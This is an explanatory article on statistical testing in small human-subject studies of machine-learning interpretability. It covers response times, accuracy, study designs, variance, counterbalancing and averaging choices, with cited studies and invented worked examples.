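# Statistical testing in small human-subject studies of interpretability: response times, sample sizes and what significance can support

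## What these studies measure and the statistics they use

In machine learning, interpretability is the extent to which people can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. Decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) and linear models (sums of the inputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight) are generally considered easy to understand, while neural networks are considered hard. Researchers test these beliefs with human-subject studies, in which they show people a model or an explanation of one, ask questions about it, and record how long each answer takes and whether it is right. Many of these studies have only a few dozen participants, so their conclusions depend heavily on a few statistical ideas.

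### Why researchers test on people

Most later studies build on the argument in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim define a system as interpretable if it can be explained to a human in terms that the human understands. Many researchers at the time declared a class of models interpretable and then looked for the best model within it. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this was partly reasonable, but it left no way to compare, for example, a model that uses few inputs with one that reasons from a few example cases.

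Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how much they involve people. Application-grounded evaluation tests experts on the real job, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation gives ordinary people a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one, and includes most timed question-and-answer studies. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal proxy, such as the number of inputs a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted such proxies mainly where earlier experiments had shown that they track what people can do.

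Recent evidence suggests that this condition matters. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. The participants saw explanations based on Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. Standard automatic measures of explanation quality poorly predicted how clear people found the explanations and how confident they felt. The explanations also raised confidence without improving accuracy, a finding that required observing people's decisions.

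Even so, tests on people are uncommon. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found 128 (0.7%) that tested explanations on people. That figure is probably too low, because the search caught only human studies mentioned in a paper's title or abstract. An earlier survey of 300 conference papers, cited by Suh and colleagues, found a share of about one in five. Cost is one likely reason for the shortage. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, call human evaluation the gold standard, but also expensive and hard to reproduce. They tested AI models as stand-in participants and recommend using them alongside user testing, not in place of it.

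### The three common tasks

In an invented example, a bank uses a small decision tree to decide on loans. The tree first checks whether the applicant earns more than 30,000 a year and refuses the loan if not. It then checks whether the applicant owes less than 5,000, and approves the loan if so and refuses it otherwise. One applicant earns 40,000 and owes 8,000.

In a **simulation task**, the participant predicts the model's output for a given input. For example, if the model refuses an applicant who passes the income question but fails the debt question, the right answer is "refuse". Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers with user studies and list simulation among the most prominent tests of what people understand. They distinguish this understanding from what people feel they understand, since the two often disagree.

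In a **verification task**, the participant also sees a suggested output and says whether it fits the model. If the suggestion is "approve", the right answer is no. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) built the experiments in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* on this task, which they compared to a salesperson checking that a recommended product suits a customer. They chose it partly because it relies on the explanation alone. Real goals, such as noticing when a system is about to make a mistake, matter more in the end, but they also draw on participants' background knowledge, which varies and is hard to control.

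In a **counterfactual task**, the input changes. For example, if the applicant's debt fell to 3,000, the output would change to "approve". The task varies between studies. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a version in which the participant works out what would have to change to produce a desired output. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) compared decision trees, logistic regression (a linear model for yes-or-no outputs) and neural networks, and had participants give the output for a slightly altered input. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used lists of if-then rules known as decision sets and asked whether a recommendation would go from right to wrong or the reverse. Finding a change that produces a given output is usually harder than working out the effect of a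 given change, so counterfactual scores from different studies are not directly comparable.

### What response time and accuracy are taken to show

Response time is the number of seconds from when a question appears until the participant submits an answer. Accuracy is the share of questions that a participant or group answers correctly. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) had 50 people predict, on four questions, what a decision tree imitating a game-playing AI would do. They took the usual view that response time reflects how efficiently people can interpret the tree and accuracy reflects how correctly they do. The reasoning is that an easier model takes fewer mental steps to follow, so people answer sooner and make fewer mistakes.

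Some researchers go further and measure an explanation's value purely by accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, defines the utility of an explanation as

$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

So if people predict a model correctly 70% of the time with an explanation and 60% without one, its utility is 10 percentage points.

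Accuracy on a simulation task shows that people can follow the model, which is narrower than understanding it. The inputs to the tree in *ReShap* were numbers without any stated meaning, such as 6909.615 for "Feature 2". A participant could compare these numbers with the thresholds in the tree and reach the right answer without knowing why the system plays as it does.

Response time is even harder to interpret, because guessing is fast. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that asking people to respond quickly, or setting a time limit, made them much less accurate, because they preferred to submit something before time ran out. When Slack and colleagues asked participants about altered inputs to a neural network, they answered much faster than when they simulated the network, but only 499 of 930 were right. Guessing would be right half the time on these questions.

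Slower answers can also be more accurate. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) compares two ways for a system to ask users which program they want. In two image-related domains, multiple-choice questions led to 52% and 60% higher accuracy but slightly longer response times. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), a study of explanations for game-playing agents, found a correlation of 0.325 between participants' total time and their accuracy, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. People who took longer tended to do somewhat better, but time accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. A claim that one model is easier therefore needs evidence from both response time and accuracy.

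### Conditions, items, trials and the two designs

A **condition** is something a study compares, such as a model type or a form of explanation. An **item** is one question or input that participants see, and a **trial** is one participant's answer to one item. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 participants each answered the same 50 questions, for a total of 50 items and 4,000 trials. The *ReShap* study had 50 participants, four items and 200 trials, but only one condition, a tree model. It can show how people coped with that tree, but not whether they would have coped better with another model.

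In a **between-subjects design**, each participant sees only one condition. The user study in *INSIGHTS* (2026) gave 54 people one kind of summary of a forecasting model's behaviour and 49 others a different kind. In a **within-subjects design**, each participant sees every condition. The 25 participants in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) each answered questions about two types of model, including how a prediction would move if an input changed. Rong and colleagues found that slightly over 55% of the studies they surveyed were between-subjects and around 30% were within-subjects. The rest were mixed, like the experiments of Lage and colleagues, in which each participant saw one subject area but all three tasks.

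When each condition has a separate group of participants, one group may happen to contain quicker people, and such differences even out only with many participants. Researchers usually address this by assigning people to groups at random. When every participant sees every condition, each person serves as their own comparison, but practice on the first condition can improve performance on the second, and tiredness can worsen it. Researchers usually address these effects by varying the order of the conditions.

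### The basic statistics, on six invented participants

Six people each answer one simulation question about a decision tree and one about a linear model, in random order. All the numbers are invented.

| Participant | Tree (seconds) | Linear model (seconds) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 26 | 6 |
| 2 | 35 | 46 | 11 |
| 3 | 28 | 30 | 2 |
| 4 | 50 | 68 | 18 |
| 5 | 24 | 31 | 7 |
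| 6 | 41 | 51 | 10 |
| Mean | 33 | 42 | 9 |

The **standard deviation** is the typical spread of individual values around their mean. For $n$ values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\bar{x}$, it is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}{n-1}}$$

For the tree times, the squared distances from the mean of 33 add up to 632. Dividing by 5 and taking the square root gives 11.2 seconds. The same steps give 5.4 seconds for the differences in the last column. That spread is much smaller because a person who is slow on one model tends to be slow on the other, and subtraction removes what the two times share.

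The **standard error** is the typical error of an estimate over repeated samples. For a mean it is $s/\sqrt{n}$, so the mean difference of 9 seconds has a standard error of 5.4/√6, or 2.2 seconds. It is easy to confuse with the standard deviation, which stays roughly the same as a study grows because recruiting more people does not make them more alike. The standard error shrinks, but halving it takes four times as many participants.

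A **confidence interval** is a range around an estimate, calculated from the standard error. With six participants, the 95% interval for a mean extends 2.57 standard errors either side of the estimate, which here gives 3.3 to 14.7 seconds. The multiplier falls towards 1.96 in large samples. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean difference. This holds if participants are independent of one another and their differences roughly follow a bell curve, though six values are too few to confirm the shape.

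This range depends heavily on the study design. If the same twelve times had come from twelve different people, six per model, the estimate would still be 9 seconds, but the interval would run from about −9 to 27 seconds, which is compatible with the tree being the slower model.

The **null hypothesis** is the assumption that there is no true difference between the conditions. The **p-value** is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. With six people, the p-value can be found by counting. If the model type made no difference, each person's two times could equally well have been swapped, which would reverse the sign of their difference. Six differences have 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of signs. Only two of these, all plus and all minus, give a mean difference of 9 seconds or more in either direction, so the p-value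 is 2/64, or 0.031.

By convention, researchers call a result **statistically significant** when the p-value is below 0.05. This cutoff is arbitrary, and in a small study a slight change in the data can move a result across it. If participant 3 had taken 26 seconds on the linear model instead of 30, the mean difference would drop only from 9 to 8.3 seconds, but four sign patterns would be at least as extreme, so the p-value would be 0.063 and the result would no longer be significant.

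Published results also fall close to the 0.05 threshold. In the *INSIGHTS* study, the two groups identified the model's behaviour correctly 77% and 68% of the time (95% intervals 71 to 83 and 62 to 74), with a p-value of 0.08. The paper calls this "only marginally statistically significant", but by the 0.05 convention it is not significant. A p-value is calculated by assuming there is no difference, so 0.08 does not mean there is an 8% chance that the two summaries are equally good.

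A p-value also doesn't show what caused a difference. If all six invented participants had answered the linear-model question first, practice alone might have made them faster on the tree, and the p-value would still have been 0.031. So when people answer faster or more accurately with one type of model, what must be true before we can call the difference real, and what else must be true before we can attribute it to the model type?

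## Why response times vary so much

Two groups of people will almost never have the same average response time, even if the models they see are equally easy to follow. Some people are quicker than others, some questions are harder, and the same person speeds up and slows down from one question to the next. To judge whether a difference is real, researchers need to know how large a difference this variation would produce by itself. That depends on where the variation comes from, because recruiting more people reduces the effect of some kinds of variation but not others.

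### The parts of a response time

A participant might take 48 seconds to work out what a linear model predicts for one loan applicant, when the average for that model is 42 seconds. The participant may read slowly, or may be quick with decision trees but dislike arithmetic. The applicant's numbers may be awkward to work with, or a phone call may have interrupted the task. Researchers can separate these explanations only by collecting many answers from many people.

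Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, did this for an experiment in which 1,020 people decided whether strings of letters were words. Just before each word, other letters flashed up that resembled it closely in one condition and hardly at all in the other. The close match made people 16 milliseconds faster on average. The last column gives the standard deviation of each part.

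| Part | Symbol | What varies | Spread (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participant | $\sigma_P$ | People's average speed | 100 |
| Item | $\sigma_I$ | The average time an item takes | 44 |
| Participant-by-condition | $\tau_P$ | How much the condition helps each person | 5 |
| Item-by-condition | $\tau_I$ | How much the condition matters for each item | 4 |
| Trial-to-trial noise | $\sigma_E$ | Everything else | 149 |

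Noise made up 65% of the total variance (the square of the standard deviation) and differences between people another 29%. The 16-millisecond effect was tiny compared with either. People hardly differed in how much the matching letters helped them, so researchers could still measure the effect precisely.

The size of an effect on response time can also vary between people. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2019), in *Power contours*, reanalysed an experiment in which 38 people responded to a target after a cue that pointed to the correct or the wrong side. A wrong cue slowed people by 51 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 41 milliseconds across people, so some participants probably lost almost no time and others twice the average.

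Both experiments used tasks that take under a second. Following a model takes much longer, so response times can vary more with people's strategies and with the items. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed people charts that explain a model's behaviour, with and without a text written by a language model. Without the text, the median time on a page ranged from 15.6 seconds for a chart about manufacturing quality to 60.8 seconds for one about predicting jobs. These times include entering ratings, but a fourfold gap between items is far larger than most effects researchers look for.

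The effect of the text on page times also differed between samples. In the main sample of 128 people, adding the text raised the overall median from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds. In an earlier sample of 63 people, the median rose from 21.4 to 41.1 seconds. An older language model wrote the texts for the earlier sample, so the materials differed as well as the people. Truss and colleagues warn against generalising from the small effect in the main sample.

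Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) point out in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that separating participant-by-condition variation from noise requires several answers per person in each condition. The six invented participants answered only one question per model, so the 5.4-second spread in their differences includes both. With enough answers, researchers can estimate each part using a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the effect of conditions while modelling variation between people and between items. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) used this kind of model to analyse response times, with separate terms for participants and for the items they judged.

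### How the parts add up in a comparison

Take a between-subjects design with $n$ people in each condition, all answering the same $m$ items. The average of $n$ independent values has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, and when we subtract one independent average from another, their variances add. The two groups contain different people, so differences in speed contribute $2\sigma_P^2/n$. The noise averages out over all $nm$ trials in each condition and contributes $2\sigma_E^2/(nm)$. The items are the same on both sides, so their general difficulty cancels, and only the item-by-condition part remains:

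$$\text{Var}_{\text{between}} = \frac{2\sigma_P^2}{n} + \frac{\tau_I^2}{m} + \frac{2\sigma_E^2}{nm}$$

In a within-subjects design, the same $n$ people answer the $m$ items under both conditions. General speed now cancels too, as it did for the six invented participants. What remains is that people differ in how much the condition matters to them:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{within}} = \frac{\tau_P^2}{n} + \frac{\tau_I^2}{m} + \frac{2\sigma_E^2}{nm}$$

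The standard error of the difference is the square root of this variance. Judd and colleagues derive the equivalent formulas for these and many other designs. Their formulas also include a term for how hard a particular person finds a particular item. This term cancels when the same person sees the same item in both conditions, and otherwise it adds to the noise.

To see how much the design matters, take some invented values for a task of about 40 seconds. Let $\sigma_P$ be 10 seconds, $\tau_P$ 4, $\tau_I$ 3 and $\sigma_E$ 12, and suppose there are 8 items. The between-subjects study has 20 people per condition and the within-subjects study has 20 people in total, so both collect 320 answers.

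| | Between-subjects | Within-subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance from people | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| Variance from items | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Variance from noise | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Standard error (seconds) | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Standard error with twice the people | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Standard error with twice the items | 3.4 | 1.5 |

To match the within-subjects study, the between-subjects study would need about 91 people per condition, or 182 in total instead of 20. Asking each person more questions would hardly help, because it only measures the same 40 people more precisely, and they would still differ in speed.

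*Chapter 4 Repeated Measures ANOVA*, part of an online guide, gives a rule for estimating this saving, from a textbook by Maxwell, Delaney and Kelley. If a between-subjects study needs $N_B$ people in total, a within-subjects study needs about $N_B(1-\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's scores in the two conditions. A study that needs 128 people between subjects would need 64 within subjects if the scores were uncorrelated, and 32 if the correlation were 0.5.

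Even in a within-subject design, asking each person more questions eventually stops helping. Baker and colleagues give the spread of people's measured effects as $\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/k}$, where $\sigma_b$ is the true spread between people, $\sigma_w$ is the trial-to-trial spread within a person and $k$ is the number of trials per person. With their values of 41 milliseconds for $\sigma_b$ and 151 for $\sigma_w$, the measured spread is 67 milliseconds after 8 trials, 53 after 20 and 42 after 200, and no number of trials can bring it below 41.

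*Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, an article on whether researchers should add participants or items, favours participants. This is right if items don't vary, because $n$ divides both of the remaining terms and $m$ divides only one. But with few items that vary a lot, as in many interpretability studies, the item term can dominate, and adding participants doesn't shrink it. That is why doubling the items helped slightly more in the within-subjects example.

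### A crowd pilot with 57 people

Differences between people can cause trouble when a method depends on their response times. Most methods for finding interpretable models use a proxy such as the size of a tree, but *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) tested models on people directly. Lage's team first trained 500 decision trees on each dataset and kept those that predicted well. They then measured how long people took to simulate one tree, used a statistical model to guess which of the others might be quicker, tested that one, and repeated the process. The search relied on the average response time, so the method only works if that average can be estimated well from a few people.

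The team first tried Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They could not easily call the same workers back each time the search chose a new tree, so each worker saw only one tree. After exclusions, 33 people answered 16 questions about a tree with medium-length paths from top to bottom, and 24 did so for one with long paths.

| | Medium paths (33 people) | Long paths (24 people) |
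| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean (seconds) | 31.62 (28.61 to 34.63) | 30.94 (28.66 to 33.22) |
| Median (seconds) | 26.86 (23.09 to 30.63) | 30.32 (27.47 to 33.17) |

Lage and colleagues describe the brackets as standard errors. If they extend one standard error each way, the standard errors of the means are 3.01 and 2.28 seconds. Multiplying each by the square root of the number of people gives the standard deviations:

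$$3.01 \times \sqrt{33} \approx 17 \text{ seconds} \qquad 2.28 \times \sqrt{24} \approx 11 \text{ seconds}$$

These are large spreads for people who average about 31 seconds. They probably reflect lasting differences between people more than noise, because each person's figure already averages 16 answers. If the noise on a single answer were 20 seconds, averaging would cut it to 5, and a 17-second spread would still leave about 16 seconds of real difference between people, which longer quizzes would not have removed.

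The difference between the two means is 0.68 seconds. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{3.01^2 + 2.28^2} \approx 3.8 \text{ seconds}$$

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +8 seconds. The tree with medium paths could be 8 seconds slower than the other or 7 seconds faster. Even if the brackets were 95% intervals, which would halve the standard errors, the interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +4 seconds and still include zero.

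The means and medians also rank the trees in opposite orders. Compared with the medium tree, the tree with long paths had a mean response time 0.7 seconds shorter but a median 3.5 seconds longer. A few very slow people probably pulled up the mean for the medium tree. The choice of average matters, but neither ranking is reliable in this pilot, and a search based on either one would have been guided by chance.

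More workers would have narrowed the interval, but the team estimated that a full search would cost around $1,000 even with groups of this size. They concluded that the variation between people was too large for the method to be worth its cost on a crowd platform.

### The same researchers, ten trees in a row

The team turned to a within-subjects design with machine-learning graduate students and postdocs. Seven took part in a search over trees that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and nine in a search over trees that predict whether a mushroom is poisonous. Each search tested ten trees in sequence, with eight questions about each, and then two more trees that did best on standard proxies, for comparison. Participants answered over 85% of the questions correctly.

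Average response times fell as each search went on, and those for the later trees were about the same as for the two comparison trees. Lage and colleagues write in the main text that "these are real improvements in response time", but they report in the appendix that they saw no statistically significant differences because of the small number of participants.

These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a true improvement can easily fail to reach significance with seven or nine people. But the data don't support calling the improvement "real". That would require ruling out both chance, which the tests did not do, and practice. The search chose each tree using the answers about earlier ones, so everyone saw the later trees after dozens of similar questions. Their times would also fall if they simply got better at reading trees.

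The team checked for practice effects by asking one person to take the same quiz ten times. The average time fell by about 2 seconds between the first and last attempts, which they judged small compared with the differences between trees. But testing one person cannot show how much practice effects vary between people, and some may speed up by much more than 2 seconds. The result also depends on that person's prior experience, since someone who had already read many trees would have had little left to learn.

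The check in which one person repeated one quiz also doesn't measure whether memory helped participants who saw ten trees. In the main runs, participants answered questions about the same data points for every tree, which kept the items equal but meant they might remember answers from earlier quizzes. Every mushroom tree had to be at least 95% accurate, so any two of them must give the same answer for at least 90% of mushrooms. Someone who recognised a mushroom from an earlier quiz could often have answered without following the new tree. Recognising one was probably hard, though, because participants saw only the features that the current tree used.

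Some evidence favours a true improvement. The later mushroom trees had fewer nodes and shorter paths, and the later income trees used fewer features, although the search had no access to these measures. People getting faster with practice cannot make a tree smaller. However, there was only one run per dataset, and practice could have steered the search by making later trees look good. The two comparison trees came last, when people had the most practice, so any practice effect would have made it harder for the search's trees to beat them.

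Although the design had to be sequential, a new group could have seen an early tree and the final tree in random order for the final test. This would have separated the effect of the trees from the effect of practice with little extra effort.

### Counterbalancing, and what carries over

Counterbalancing means varying the order so that each condition comes first equally often. Suppose people truly take 9 seconds longer on a linear model than on a tree, and practice saves 4 seconds on whichever comes second. People who see the tree first will show a difference of 5 seconds, because practice helps them on the linear model. People who see the linear model first will show a difference of 13 seconds. The average difference is 9 seconds, so the practice effect cancels.

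Having half the participants start with each model cancels the effect of practice only if practice saves the same amount of time in both orders. Suppose people are 9 seconds faster with a decision tree than with a linear model, and using the tree first saves them 4 seconds on the linear model. If using the linear model first teaches them a trick that saves 10 seconds on the tree, the measured difference will be 5 seconds in the tree-first group and 19 in the linear-first group, for an average of 12. This is a carry-over effect, in which one condition changes how people perform in the next. The error is half the gap between the two savings, or 3 seconds here, and recruiting more people does not reduce it.

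Worse, we cannot detect the problem from the two differences, because we would also see differences of 5 and 19 seconds if the true difference were 12 and practice saved 7 seconds in both orders. The only other evidence is whether one group is faster overall, and ordinary differences between people can easily hide that or produce it by chance.

In the study by Truss and colleagues, half of the 128 participants saw all seven charts without the text first, and half saw them with it first. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding more when the charts without text came first. Practice would produce this pattern, because people would be more familiar with the charts the second time, when the text appeared. So would carry-over, because people who had already read the text could remember it when they saw the charts alone. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot separate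 carry-over from the effect of the text without further assumptions, and they added an analysis of the first block only.

That analysis avoids carry-over, but it turns a within-subjects study into a between-subjects one with half the people in each condition. In the invented example, the standard error would rise from 1.9 to 5.0 seconds.

Practice and carry-over can occur together. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, a brain-imaging study, people in both order groups responded faster in the second block, which counterbalancing can handle. But those who began with the stressful condition were slower in the decision task than those who began with the calm one, which suggests that the stress had carried over. In *The influence of error detection and error significance*, the researchers did not counterbalance because they expected people who had been asked to judge their own answers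 to keep doing so afterwards. The condition without judging therefore always came first. This order avoids that carry-over, but it leaves practice and tiredness mixed up with the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

The effect of order varies from task to task. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 713 people in total corrected a fictional image classifier. The classifier made most of its mistakes early for some groups and late for others. Within a session, the order had a small effect on how far people agreed with the classifier, and between two sessions it had none. Learning had a much larger effect in a gambling task that Baker and colleagues reanalysed. The 504 players mostly chose from the bad decks of cards for the first 20 or so turns and from the good ones in the last 40, a reversal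 that an average over all 100 turns would not show.

When carry-over looks likely, for instance because one condition teaches people how the model works, separate groups are usually better, even though they require more participants. Judd and colleagues also caution that people who see both conditions may guess what the study is about.

### Using the same items in both conditions

Both formulas assume that every item appears in both conditions. If participants answer one set of questions about the tree and another about the linear model, differences in question difficulty no longer cancel, and the item term grows from $\tau_I^2/m$ to $2\sigma_I^2/m$. If $\sigma_I$ is 8 seconds in the invented example, the variance from items rises from 1.1 to 16, and the standard error of the within-subjects study rises from 1.9 to 4.3 seconds. Adding participants would not reduce the item variance, because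 they would all answer the same unequal questions.

A drawback of reusing items within subjects is that people may remember them. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, participants saw each of 600 images twice, once for 50 milliseconds and once for 200. The researchers compared accuracy on the first and second viewings. For the 50-millisecond images, the data were about four times as likely if accuracy had stayed the same as if it had changed. This suggests that repetition matters little when people only glimpse a photograph, but people who spend 40 seconds working out an answer are more likely to remember it.

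A compromise is to show each person every item only once, with half the items under each condition, and swap the halves for other participants so that each item still appears equally often in both conditions. Each person then gives half as many answers, so the noise term doubles. It also grows because the difficulty that a particular person has with a particular item no longer cancels.

### Measuring people beforehand

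If each person can see only one condition, researchers can still remove some of the variation between people by measuring their speed beforehand. Everyone first does the same few tasks, and the analysis then adjusts for each person's baseline speed (a covariate), in effect comparing people with others of similar speed. If baseline speed correlates at $r$ with speed in the main task, the variance between people falls to $(1-r^2)$ of its original size. A correlation of 0.7 would remove about half of it. In the invented between-subjects study, this would reduce the standard error from 3.6 to 2.8 seconds, almost as much as doubling the number of people would.

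Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, used this method with 66 people who solved sliding-block puzzles. One group of 22 had no help, another could ask an AI for moves, and the third received moves automatically after a pause. Each puzzle began with a budget of $3, which fell by a cent for every second and five cents for every AI move. Everyone solved the same two puzzles without help before the five main puzzles.

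The baseline budget strongly predicted how much money people had left in the main puzzles (p < 0.001). Chi-squared statistics allow a rough comparison of the effects in this analysis, with larger values meaning stronger evidence. The statistic was 284 for the difficulty of the puzzle, 38 for the baseline and 7 for the type of help, which was under study. The effects of the puzzles and of people's own ability were therefore much easier to detect than the effect of the help, and an analysis that ignored them would have treated most of that variation as noise.

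However, the baseline did not significantly predict precision (p = 0.098), which measures how few unnecessary moves were made. Two puzzles may be too few to measure precision well, or precision without help may have little to do with precision when an AI makes some of the moves. A covariate that barely predicts the outcome removes little variance, and the time spent measuring it could have gone to more questions in the main task.

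A baseline should also be measured before participants encounter their condition, which could otherwise affect it. Luo and colleagues had participants try their assigned type of help on a practice puzzle before solving the baseline puzzles. If watching the AI had taught some of them a better way to play, their baseline scores would already include part of its effect, and adjusting for those scores would remove that part from the result. One practice puzzle probably changed little, but measuring the baseline first would have ruled out any such effect on the baseline.

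## Which average to compare, and which responses to exclude

If 20 people each answer 8 questions about a model, the study has 160 response times for that model. Researchers usually discard a few of them and reduce the rest to one average. Both steps come before any statistical test, and either one can change which model appears easier.

### Why response times have a long right tail

Response times have a lower limit, because reading a question, following a model and pressing a key all take time, but they have no upper limit. Someone who usually takes 30 seconds can't save more than 30 seconds on any question, but can lose several minutes by misreading a decision tree or being interrupted. A plot of many response times is therefore right-skewed, with a hump on the left and a long tail on the right.

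*Comparison of Different Response Time Outlier Exclusion Methods* (Berger and Kiefer, 2021) describes the ex-Gaussian distribution, a widely used model of this shape. It treats each response time as the sum of a random value from a bell curve and one from an exponential distribution, in which larger values are increasingly rare. The exponential part produces the tail. The model fits real response times very well but has little theory behind it.

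Skew pulls the mean away from the typical response. *Reaction Times and other Skewed Distributions* (Rousselet and Wilcox, 2020) gives the example of a strongly skewed ex-Gaussian distribution with a mean of 600 milliseconds and a median of 509, in which about 63% of the times are shorter than the mean.

### One slow answer among ten

Suppose five people answer a question about a decision tree and five others answer the same question about a linear model. Their ten response times are invented.

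| | Times (seconds) | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree | 22, 25, 30, 34, 129 | 48 | 30 | 37.3 |
| Linear model | 28, 33, 38, 43, 58 | 40 | 38 | 38.8 |

The tree is 8 seconds slower by the mean but 8 seconds faster by the median. The 129-second answer is entirely responsible for this difference. If that person had taken 39 seconds, the tree's mean would have been 30 seconds. The mean and the median also ranked two trees in opposite orders in the 2018 crowd pilot.

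The **arithmetic mean** is the total time divided by the number of answers, so it is the right average when the total matters. If these times were typical, a bank whose staff checked 1,000 loan decisions would need about 13 hours with the tree and 11 with the linear model, including the slow answers. The **median** is the time within which half of the answers were given. It describes an ordinary response and is not affected by how slow the slowest ones are.

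The **geometric mean** takes the logarithm of each time, averages the logarithms and converts the result back to seconds:

$$G = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln t_i\right)$$

A slow answer raises the geometric mean less than the arithmetic mean. Changing one response time from 39 seconds to 129 raises the tree's arithmetic mean by 18 seconds and its geometric mean by 8. If the logarithms of the times are distributed symmetrically, the geometric mean estimates the same value as the median, usually more precisely, because it uses every response time. In simulations based on 61 usability tasks, Sauro and Lewis found that the geometric mean estimated the centre of the population with 13% less error and 22% less bias than the sample median.

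*Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (Mutahar and Miller, 2022) compares tree and linear explanations of an image classifier. It reports both the arithmetic and the geometric mean of the time people spent on six test questions. People were slightly faster with the tree by both averages, but the difference was not significant. Reporting both averages is an easy way to show that a ranking doesn't depend on one or two slow participants.

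Averaged over many small samples, the median response time comes out higher than the true median. Response times are more spread out above the true median than below it, so unusually high sample medians are further off than unusually low ones. For their most skewed distribution, Rousselet and Wilcox found an excess of 19 milliseconds with 8 trials and 1 millisecond with 100 trials. On a 30-second task with the same shape of distribution, the excess with 8 trials would be about 1 second.

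This bias cancels when both conditions have the same number of trials, but it can produce a false difference when they don't. Miller (2023), in *Another Warning about Median Reaction Time*, simulated 5,000 experiments in which 60 people answered 51 trials in one condition and 5 in the other, with no true difference. The condition with 5 trials came out significantly slower in 17.8% of the experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. Rousselet and Wilcox recommend correcting the bias by repeatedly resampling the observed times. Miller agrees that this removes the false positives (significant results where no true difference exists), but found that corrected medians often detect true differences less well than plain means do. Neither method is best in every case, as Rousselet and Wilcox acknowledge. Studies with few questions per person should avoid uncorrected medians when the trial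 counts are unequal.

### Seconds or percentages

Taking logarithms also changes the comparison from differences in seconds to ratios, since $\ln a - \ln b = \ln(a/b)$. Going from 10 to 12 seconds and going from 60 to 72 both raise the logarithm by 0.182, so both count as a 20% slowdown in an analysis of log times, although the first adds 2 seconds and the second adds 12.

The six invented participants in the first section took 2 to 18 seconds longer on the linear model. Five of them were 24% to 36% slower, and the geometric average over all six was 26%. "26% slower" describes most of these people better than "9 seconds slower", because people who were slower overall lost more seconds. Ratios suit questions about people or items whose usual times differ widely, but a question about cost or deadlines, such as whether a doctor can check a model's advice within a short appointment, is better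 answered in seconds.

### The dispute over transformation

Many researchers take logarithms of response times, or use the inverse $1/t$, because standard mixed-effects models assume that the variation left after accounting for people, items and conditions follows a bell curve with the same spread everywhere. Raw times break this assumption, and a few extreme values can dominate the result. The University of Rochester's *Analysis tips for types of data we frequently work with* includes advice from the psycholinguist Florian Jaeger, who prefers transforming times to excluding the slow ones.

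Lo and Andrews (2015), in *To transform or not to transform*, object that the transformed analysis may no longer test the researcher's hypothesis. They prefer a generalised mixed-effects model, which keeps the times in seconds but assumes a skewed distribution in place of a bell curve. The researcher also chooses a link function, which sets the scale on which the conditions are compared. Let $x$ be 0 for the tree and 1 for the linear model. The three main options are

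$$E[\ln T] = a + bx \qquad \ln E[T] = a + bx \qquad E[T] = a + bx$$

The equation on the left models log times, and $e^b$ is a ratio of geometric means. The middle one is a generalised model with a log link, and $e^b$ is a ratio of arithmetic means. The one on the right is a generalised model with no transformation, and $b$ is a difference in seconds. For the ten invented times, the linear model comes out 4% slower with the first equation, 17% faster with the second and 8 seconds faster with the third. A generalised model with a skewed distribution describes the uncertainty better, but in a simple comparison like this one it doesn't protect the estimate from the 129-second answer.

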